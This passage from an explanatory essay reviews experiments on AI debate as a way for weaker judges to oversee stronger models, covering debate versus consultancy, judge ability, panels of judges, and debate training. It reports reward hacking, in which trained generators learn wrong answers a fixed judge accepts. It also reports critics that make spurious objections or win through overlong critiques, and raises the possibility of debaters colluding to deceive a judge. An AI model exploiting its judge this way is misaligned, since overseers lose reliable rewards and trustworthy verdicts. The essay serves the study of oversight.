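To get more persuasive debaters, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model pick the one most likely to win the judge over. The second model wasn't told which answer was right. They then ranked 20 debaters in a tournament, giving each one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If C is the honest debater's rating for right answers and I is the opponent's rating for wrong ones,

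odds that the right answer wins = 10^((C − I)/400).

This is like the odds model above, with skill measured in points. A lead of 191 points gives odds of 3 to 1, and a lead of 382 gives 9 to 1. Debaters had higher ratings when defending right answers, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall.

But Khan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy with copies of the same debater on both sides. The debaters' general skill cancels out, so accuracy depends only on how much it helps to be right. The AI judges' 76% accuracy corresponds to a truth factor of about 3, and the human judges' 88% to about 7. Suttle and Lillis always used two different advocates in their main experiment, so differences in skill also affected the result.

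The two findings are therefore compatible. If better debaters on both sides raise the truth factor from 3 to 5, accuracy rises from 75% to 83%. If only one side improves and becomes nine times as skilled as the other, accuracy falls to 61% with a truth factor of 3 and to 67% with a truth factor of 5. In Khan and colleagues' own formula, a dishonest debater will usually beat an honest one if the dishonest debater's rating for wrong answers is higher than the honest debater's rating for right ones.

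The kind of question also matters. A story usually contains a passage that settles the question, and a debater can quote it. An appeal that divides experienced judges has no such passage, so being right probably helps less and skill matters more. The advocates in the legal experiment also wrote only one argument each and couldn't reply to each other. Khan and colleagues limit their result to debates with verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could make up a different story. They add that their models' training favoured honesty, and a model with more practice at lying might do better when defending wrong answers.

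When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. This suggests that improving the honest debater would help judges most. Helping only that debater requires already knowing the answer, so the practical choice is to improve both.

AI advocates offer another remedy, which is to have them argue the case twice and swap sides. A judge can accept the result if the same answer wins both times and treat the case as undecided otherwise. In the odds model, the skill factor then cancels out. With a truth factor of 3 and a ninefold gap in skill, the same answer wins both debates only 27% of the time, but it is the true one in 90% of those cases. The remaining 73% stay undecided, and the judge at least knows that the verdict depended on who was arguing. (The calculation assumes that the judge's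 errors in the two debates are independent. A misconception that favours one answer would affect both.)

### Persuasion with nobody to answer it

In Khan and colleagues' tests of consultancy, where only one advocate argues, judges instead became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. The added persuasiveness helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers, perhaps because the models could already defend right answers well and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

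AI systems are now very good at this kind of one-sided persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The experts still lost after training with a tool that let them practise against the same AI.

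The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After the training, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. A limit on length might therefore remove much of the gap between a human advocate and an AI one. Both experiments with AI judges limited length, to 300 words per argument in the legal cases and 900 words for a whole debate about a story, so they may understate what a more capable advocate could gain without a limit. In the conversations, however, nobody argued against the AI, so they don't show how much of its advantage would remain against a competent opponent.

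### A judge who falls further behind

Making the advocates equally capable removes the gap between them, but not the gap between them and the judge. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment with AI models, the judge couldn't read the story but was otherwise about as capable as the debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies judges who were less capable in general.

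Engels and colleagues had a range of AI models act as judges and debaters, with the same model playing both debaters in each debate. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better or worse at leading a given judge to the wrong answer. The researchers expected this, because a more persuasive model argues better on both sides of the debate. They found a similar pattern for questions about stories and for logic puzzles. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, however, ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

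Stronger debaters don't seem to make things worse for a weak judge as long as they are evenly matched, but the judge's own ability still matters. Engels and colleagues estimate that when the debaters are 400 points above the judge, a lead at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, oversight by debate succeeds only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. Success rates in three other contests between a weak overseer and a stronger model were only 9% to 14%, but random play almost never wins those contests, so the higher figure for debate doesn't mean that debate protects the judge better.

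The 51.7% is also based on help that a lone judge wouldn't have. The judge can oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the debaters' level. The number of steps is chosen to give the best result, and every step has to succeed. For larger gaps between the judge and the debaters, the estimates are even closer to 50%.

These figures are rough because they come from extending straight lines fitted to a small range of models. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters, who were prompted to play their parts, really competed. Two capable debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and then their being evenly matched wouldn't help.

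## How accurate are weak judges in experiments?

The figure of 51.7% for a judge 400 points below the debaters is an extrapolation. Other researchers have given weak judges questions with known answers and counted how many the judges got right after hearing rival advocates. Some found gains of more than 30 percentage points over guessing, others found no gain, and a few found that judges got worse. The results depended largely on whether the advocates had evidence that the judge couldn't see.

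### Evidence the judge cannot see

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The workers rotated through three versions of the task, in which they saw the story alone, the story with short passages chosen by two writers arguing for opposing answers, or the story with both the passages and the writers' arguments. They did best with the passages but no arguments, and worst with the story alone.

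The two writers had worked separately, so neither had answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who had the story and the passages chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments did so 72.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be noise.

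In both of these experiments the judges could look at the story themselves. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) saw only what the debaters wrote and the quotations the debaters chose, which the software marked as genuine. Most participants were on New York University's debate team. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

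The results are more impressive when compared with guessing, because the debates closed about four fifths of the gap between guessing and the best achievable score, although the judges saw only 3.5% of the average story. Michael and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. The stories were fiction, so the judges started with almost no idea of the answer, and in 91% of the debates they put their initial chance of being right between 45% and 55%.

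The judges' mistakes suggest that the second advocate helped by bringing out evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a rival would have had every reason to quote it. Debates more often went wrong because the honest debater overlooked useful evidence (46% of the wrong verdicts) or because the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other (25%).

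With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The experiment was in 2023, and AI systems have since become more persuasive than expert humans, at least when nobody argues against them.

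### Evidence in plain view

Khan and colleagues' scores of 76% and 88% also came from judges who couldn't read the story. In such an experiment, an advocate can help a great deal just by showing the judge a passage they have never seen. In the fire case, the equivalent would be the defendant's accountant handing over a delivery note. The accountant also has to point out that a calculation already in front of the judge marks the same stock down twice, which is harder because the judge has to follow the objection.

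A person supervising a more capable AI will often need the second kind of help, because they may have the whole computer program or scientific proposal and still be unable to tell whether it's good.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI models as judges on nine sets of questions. In three sets, only the debaters could see an article containing the evidence. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, programming, logic and science, and hid nothing from the judge. When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate after a debate than alone, but less accurate than when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters a small advantage or none.

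Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, although Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy with assigned answers is probably easy to beat. When they let the advocates choose which answer to defend, a lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

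Judges do better with debate than with consultancy partly because they read a case for each answer, whether or not the advocates reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge reads two separate cases, one for each answer. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time after one case, 62.0% after two separate cases, and 65.7% after a debate. Adding the second case accounts for more than half of the nine-point difference between one case and a debate.

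### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) looks more closely at judges who can see everything. A strong AI model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting separately as a critic, says whether it agrees and argues its view. A weaker model then decides whether the proposed answer is right. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, which has the proposer but no critic.

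The researchers didn't use plain accuracy, because a judge can score well on it by nearly always giving the same verdict. They calculated a score for each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", and averaged them. If a judge gives a verdict correctly H times, gives it mistakenly A times, and fails to give it M times when it was due, the score for that verdict is

F1 = 2H / (2H + A + M).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves all 100. The judge's accuracy is 75%, but its F1 score is 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

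The table gives debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in hundredths, with 95% intervals. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, with the figure for consultancy first and debate second.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
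| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Three of the five pairs gained. The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. In those three pairs, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This pattern is useful if the verdicts will train another model, because approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake.

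Two things separated the pairs that gained from those that didn't. First, the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is after seeing only the proposed answer. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was at most about a point better than the judge. All five debaters, including the two that didn't help, were better at checking answers than at finding them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

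Second, the judge has to check the criticism instead of repeating it. When given only the proposer's argument, gpt-oss-20B usually worked through the problem itself, but when a critic was added, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. A human judge might similarly note that two accountants disagree and pick one without redoing the subtraction.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the proposed answer and the critic's first statement agreed with judges of full debates on 94% to 99% of verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* similarly found that, in debates about hidden stories, judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. A single independent criticism may therefore be most of what a judge needs when deciding. A second defender was not a substitute for a critic. On the programming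 problems, hearing two consultants who each defended their own answer brought no significant gain for the stronger Qwen judge and made the weaker one significantly worse.

The gain is also larger when the judge is weaker. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the debate score stayed at about 0.84, which cut debate's advantage from 14 points to 3. In the pairs that gained, judges who heard a critic scored within three points of the critic itself, so the critic's ability seems to limit how well the judge can score.

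Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. The two conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell whether a judge needs both or only one. And these critics were free to say what they thought. If an accountant were paid to find fault with a correct figure, a judge whose verdicts tracked the accountant's stated opinion would probably reject that figure.

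### People and AI judges on the same questions

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) had people and AI models judge the same set of debates. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Most people would not have known the answer, though nothing was hidden as the stories had been.

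The experiments involved 507 people, only 92 of them in the main debate condition. Accuracy in that group rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. The 80 people who heard a single consultant didn't become more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate group.

Guessing would give 50%, so these judges started below chance and ended a little above it. The 95% interval for the final 57.6% (53 right answers out of 92) runs from about 47% to 67%. The debates made people more accurate, but the experiment can't rule out that their final accuracy was no better than chance. The low start is partly due to the design, because the researchers wrote plausible false statements and arranged for about half of the participants to hold a mistaken view of the general topic.

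Even so, the debates tended to move people toward the right answer. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. If people had been switching at random, the two groups would have switched at similar rates.

The AI judges began in a very different position. The figures below are for judges without any instructions about what to believe.

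| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

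The paper's title fairly describes who improved, but not who was more accurate. Every AI judge was more accurate before reading the debate than the people were after reading it, probably because the models' training data included the facts. After the debate, only Gemma-3-4B was less accurate than the people.

Gemma's accuracy collapsed because it mostly favoured whichever argument it read first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second, which averages to near 50%. Llama-3.1-8B had the same weakness. Debate can make a judge like this less accurate even when nobody argues deceptively, because the judge replaces its own fairly good answer with one that depends on the order of the arguments.

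The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, since an equally capable judge has nothing to learn from them and a far weaker one can't evaluate their arguments. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, the three small open models were too weak, and GPT-5.2 was in between. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern when nothing was hidden from the judge.

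The idea fits the programming experiments quite well, since there too a better judge gained less from debate and the weakest judge gained nothing. It fits the rest of this experiment less well. GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have been even closer to the debater, unless what matters is belonging to the same model family. People presumably had the largest gap to the debater, yet they gained the most. They also had the most room to improve, while several of the AI judges were already right nine times out of ten. The researchers didn't vary the gap while holding everything else fixed, so this is all still a guess.

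### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge with a firm belief might ignore the better argument, or a debate might correct the belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with 68 people judging claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o played the advocates, with access to relevant sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

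Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59% to 64%. The researchers say that debate helped the mainstream group most, because its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for them and 4.7 points for sceptics, a result that could be chance. But that difference between the groups comes from the effects of consultancy.

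Most of the harm to accuracy came from consultants who argued against a judge's correct answer. Mainstream judges kept that answer in only 39.5% of such sessions, and sceptics in 60.9%. A single confident expert may more easily mislead people who generally trust experts, though this is speculation. When an opposing expert was present, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancy.

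Holding mainstream beliefs didn't make people much better at the task. Before hearing a debate, the two groups were right 64% and 62% of the time. The claims were often narrow, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and a general attitude to the pandemic doesn't settle a question like that. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well debate would work on people whose beliefs strongly favor one answer. Each person also judged several claims, so the 448 sessions are less informative than sessions with 448 different people would have been.

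Researchers can test the effect of stronger beliefs on AI judges by writing the beliefs into their instructions. In the October 2026 experiments, two models were told to hold a mistaken view of the topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The instructions also told the judges to stay in character but change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so it is hard to tell open-mindedness from obedience in these results.

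In the COVID-19 experiments, by contrast, giving GPT-4o the beliefs and background of a particular participant seemed to improve its accuracy. GPT-4o judges with these personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for plain GPT-4o and 70.1% for the human judges. The October 2026 paper suggests that the difference may come from how strongly a planted belief overrides what the model already knows. In that paper's experiments, the override was strong.

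### Panels of judges

If single judges are only slightly better than chance, it's natural to ask whether several would do better. Suppose each judge is right with probability p and the judges make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, a gain of about five points. If all three make the same mistakes, the panel is still right only 60% of the time, so the two extra judges add nothing. If each judge is right less than half the time, a panel of independent judges does worse than a single judge.

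*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports on 72 panels of three people, which the researchers formed afterwards by grouping participants from three of the experiments who had read the same debate and answered separately. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident people more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. Its 95% interval is about 54% to 75%, so the panels were clearly better than chance, unlike the single judges.

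The extra weight for confidence raised the number of correct panels only from 45 to 47. But other evidence suggests that confidence after a debate is related to accuracy. Among a larger group of people who had read debates, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for those who put their confidence at 85 or more, though only about a quarter were that confident. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they were at least 95% sure, as they were right 88% of the time.

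Discussion was less useful than voting. In one of those three experiments, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63% before discussion and 62% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This suggests that letting a court's judges confer would make them more confident without making their verdict more accurate.

Panels of similar AI judges had a worse problem, which was that judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold a correct view of the topic and some a mistaken one. After the copies discussed a debate, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, 54% of minority judges gave way, compared with 5% of majority judges. Minority judges gave up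 right answers at least as readily as wrong ones, so being outnumbered evidently mattered more than their reasons. Forcing agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy. Copies of one model tend to share their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. Goldman raised the same problem about counting an expert's followers.

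Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but made no significant difference in panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges. The researchers had also given the judges in the mixed panels different demographic backgrounds to imitate, so it isn't clear whether the gain came from the variety of models or the variety of personas.

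## What happens when advocates are trained to win over a fixed judge?

Few of the advocates in those experiments had practised on the judge they faced. Developers who use debate to train AI systems would have them practise on the same judge repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward is a judge's verdict, the model learns to say what that judge accepts, which isn't always true. A judge who rarely errs on ordinary arguments may then err often, because training favours arguments that mislead that judge.

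Suppose an AI accountant estimates fire losses and gets 60% of them right. The judge accepts 90% of the right estimates and 30% of the ordinary wrong ones. Another 1% are wrong in a way this judge never notices, so the judge accepts them all. In each round of training, the share of each kind of estimate grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

| Rounds of training | Estimates the judge accepts | Estimates that are right |
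|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 91% | 88% |
| 40 | 95% | 47% |
| 60 | 99% | 10% |

Training helps at first because the accountant stops giving ordinary wrong estimates. But the judge accepts wrong estimates whose errors it doesn't notice slightly more often than right ones, so the accountant eventually gives mostly those. The judge doesn't change, and anyone who saw only the verdicts would think the accountant was still improving. AI researchers call this reward hacking or, when the reward comes from a judge, judge hacking or judge exploitation.

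Something similar happens in practice. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small language models on school mathematics, using a model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason and got most answers right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

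A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, even though all three had to accept an answer for it to pass. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging helped far more, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem itself, which a judge far weaker than the advocates usually can't.

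A few wrong verdicts can also do damage in theory. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study a learner that sees only the judge's verdicts on debates, never the right answers. For any d above 1, they construct problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add about k mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how harmful a few errors usually are.

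### Training with a critic

Researchers had trained debaters before. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for example, training helped judges who couldn't see the story under discussion. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether an opponent could prevent judge exploitation when the judge sees everything. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

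A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both generator and critic. As generator, it wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and as critic, it argued against each solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the criticism and judged whether the final answer was right. Training changed the larger model in both roles but left the judge fixed. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

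The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was its share of the votes and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes for the generator gave them 0.75 and 0.25. Through the votes, each side could gain only at the other's expense. Separately, a response in the wrong format got a negative reward whatever the judge decided, and a critique that ran too long lost part of its reward. Kenton and colleagues had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded right answers directly.

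| Source of the reward | Generator's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

True answers are roughly the best reward one could hope for, so the gap between the first and last rows is what a poor judge costs. With one more decimal place, the critic recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

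of that gap. The percentage is less precise than it looks, because the 77.3% comes from a single run. If it had been one point lower, the same gain would have closed 57% of the gap, and if one point higher, 37%. Kenton and colleagues also concede that their statistics are overconfident, because they count repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

What happened after the peak matters more. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's quality by how well its verdicts correlated with the truth. Let A be the number of right answers the judge accepts, B the right answers it rejects, C the wrong answers it accepts and D the wrong answers it rejects. The measure, called the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

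(A·D − B·C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(B + D)(C + D)).

The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the truth is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The correlation is 0.73. If training then teaches the generator to write wrong answers that this judge accepts, and the number accepted rises from 5 to 20, the correlation falls to 0.19, although the judge is still right 75% of the time.

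Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily as training went on. The judge accepted more and more solutions, while the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

This is more useful than two extra points of accuracy because developers need an AI judge most when they have no answer key. Without one, they can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training. In the AI accountant example, the verdicts look better after 40 rounds than after five.

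The same example suggests how a critic might help. The critic only needs to expose enough of the unnoticed errors that the judge accepts estimates containing them less often than correct ones. If criticism cut the acceptance rate of these flawed estimates from 100% to 80% and left the other rates unchanged, they would have almost vanished by round 40. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the judge held up in their experiment.

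The critic's honesty doesn't explain this. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, since it got no reward when the judge accepted a solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behaviour in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an article with the same title as the paper, because developers would keep only the generator's first answer in deployment. They can therefore treat the critic like a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

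The rewards also overrode instructions to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers, it started with low accuracy but reached a similar peak accuracy. They call this a fairly mild test and haven't yet tested a model that learned to mislead through training.

Other ways of protecting the judge failed. The generator exploited the judge faster when the judge was asked to pick the better of two solutions than when it was shown only one. Making the generator write its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside the generator did no better than having no critic.

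### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the generator exploited this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's quality, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With rebuttal, the generator became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic but no rebuttal. The weakened judge's verdicts were worse than the normal judge's from the start, but they deteriorated at about the same rate.

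A rebuttal probably helped because the critic had learned to make false objections, which the weakened judge often believed. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found no benefit without training, but left open whether rebuttals would matter in training. The untrained critics in that study seldom invented objections, so a rebuttal had little to correct. Rebuttals may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge can't check an objection and the critic gains from making one whether or not it is true.

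The judge's ability still matters a great deal. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with the small Qwen3-4B as judge soon earned higher scores from it, but showed only limited improvement when rated by a much larger model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that the better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began, the less deeply training exploited it.

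### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a limit on length, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge gave long critiques too much weight. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. A generator that loses whatever it writes is not rewarded for choosing right answers over wrong ones.

The critic has an advantage because it speaks second and can fit its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the part of the critique the judge saw, with a penalty for going over. The critic could still reason privately for longer. All three limits kept the judge's quality and the generator's accuracy fairly stable, though the critic still occasionally dominated at 150 words.

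The longer critiques misled this judge even though it could read them, whereas courts cap filings so that a judge has time to read them. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

The word limit is harmless when an error is easy to point out, such as a mistake in addition. It matters more when the error is subtle. For example, a critic who wants to show that the defendant's accountant marked the stock down twice for age may need to quote the shop's books, explain how the shop set its prices, and compare several items. If that takes 400 words, a critic limited to 150 can name the error but must leave out most of the proof. A capable judge could work out the rest, but a weak one might see only an unsupported claim.

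A critic may struggle to convince the judge even when it is trained with true answers. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic this way. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for its own classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

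All these results come from mathematics problems with definite answers. In subjects without definite answers, a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

### A critic that exploits the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

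A critic can mislead the judge without stopping the generator from learning. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a critic's false objections halve both rates, to 45% and 15%. It is now a poor judge because it rejects most right answers, but training still favours right answers because the judge accepts them three times as often as wrong ones. The generator stops learning only if the critic wins so often that this difference disappears, which may have happened in the runs without a word limit.

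Kenton and colleagues point to several differences between the two experiments. Wells and colleagues used easier problems. Their model could already solve most of them, and their judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by restricting the length of its reasoning. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, which left more mathematics for the models to learn. The 150-word limit is probably part of the explanation too, since the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment exploited the judge without it. With so many differences, it's hard to tell which mattered most.

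In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for training that needs less compute. They had a model write many answers to the same question and kept the one the judge scored highest. Like training, this favours answers that exploit the judge's rare errors. If one answer in 50 has a flaw that makes the judge score it above every answer without the flaw, the highest-scoring of ten answers will have the flaw 18% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 will have it 64% of the time. They optimised the critic the same way, by keeping the critique that most lowered the judge's score.

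The experiments used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater. Selecting answers by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the harm from exploiting the judge on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal as well improved results on the programming problems and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs. For the proofs, giving the generator more room to reason worked better than debate.

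A follow-up comment on the article reports that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, whereas searching for the most damaging critique added almost nothing. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a critic has to train alongside the generator, but selection only picks from answers the model would have written anyway, while training can teach it to write answers whose flaws a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also allows that a stronger critic might matter under more pressure or on harder questions.

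Selection also can't show whether a trick that works on one question carries over to others. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems more easily than learning to answer correctly. They suggest that a judge may make the same errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a generator trained on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could learn to fool it on many others.
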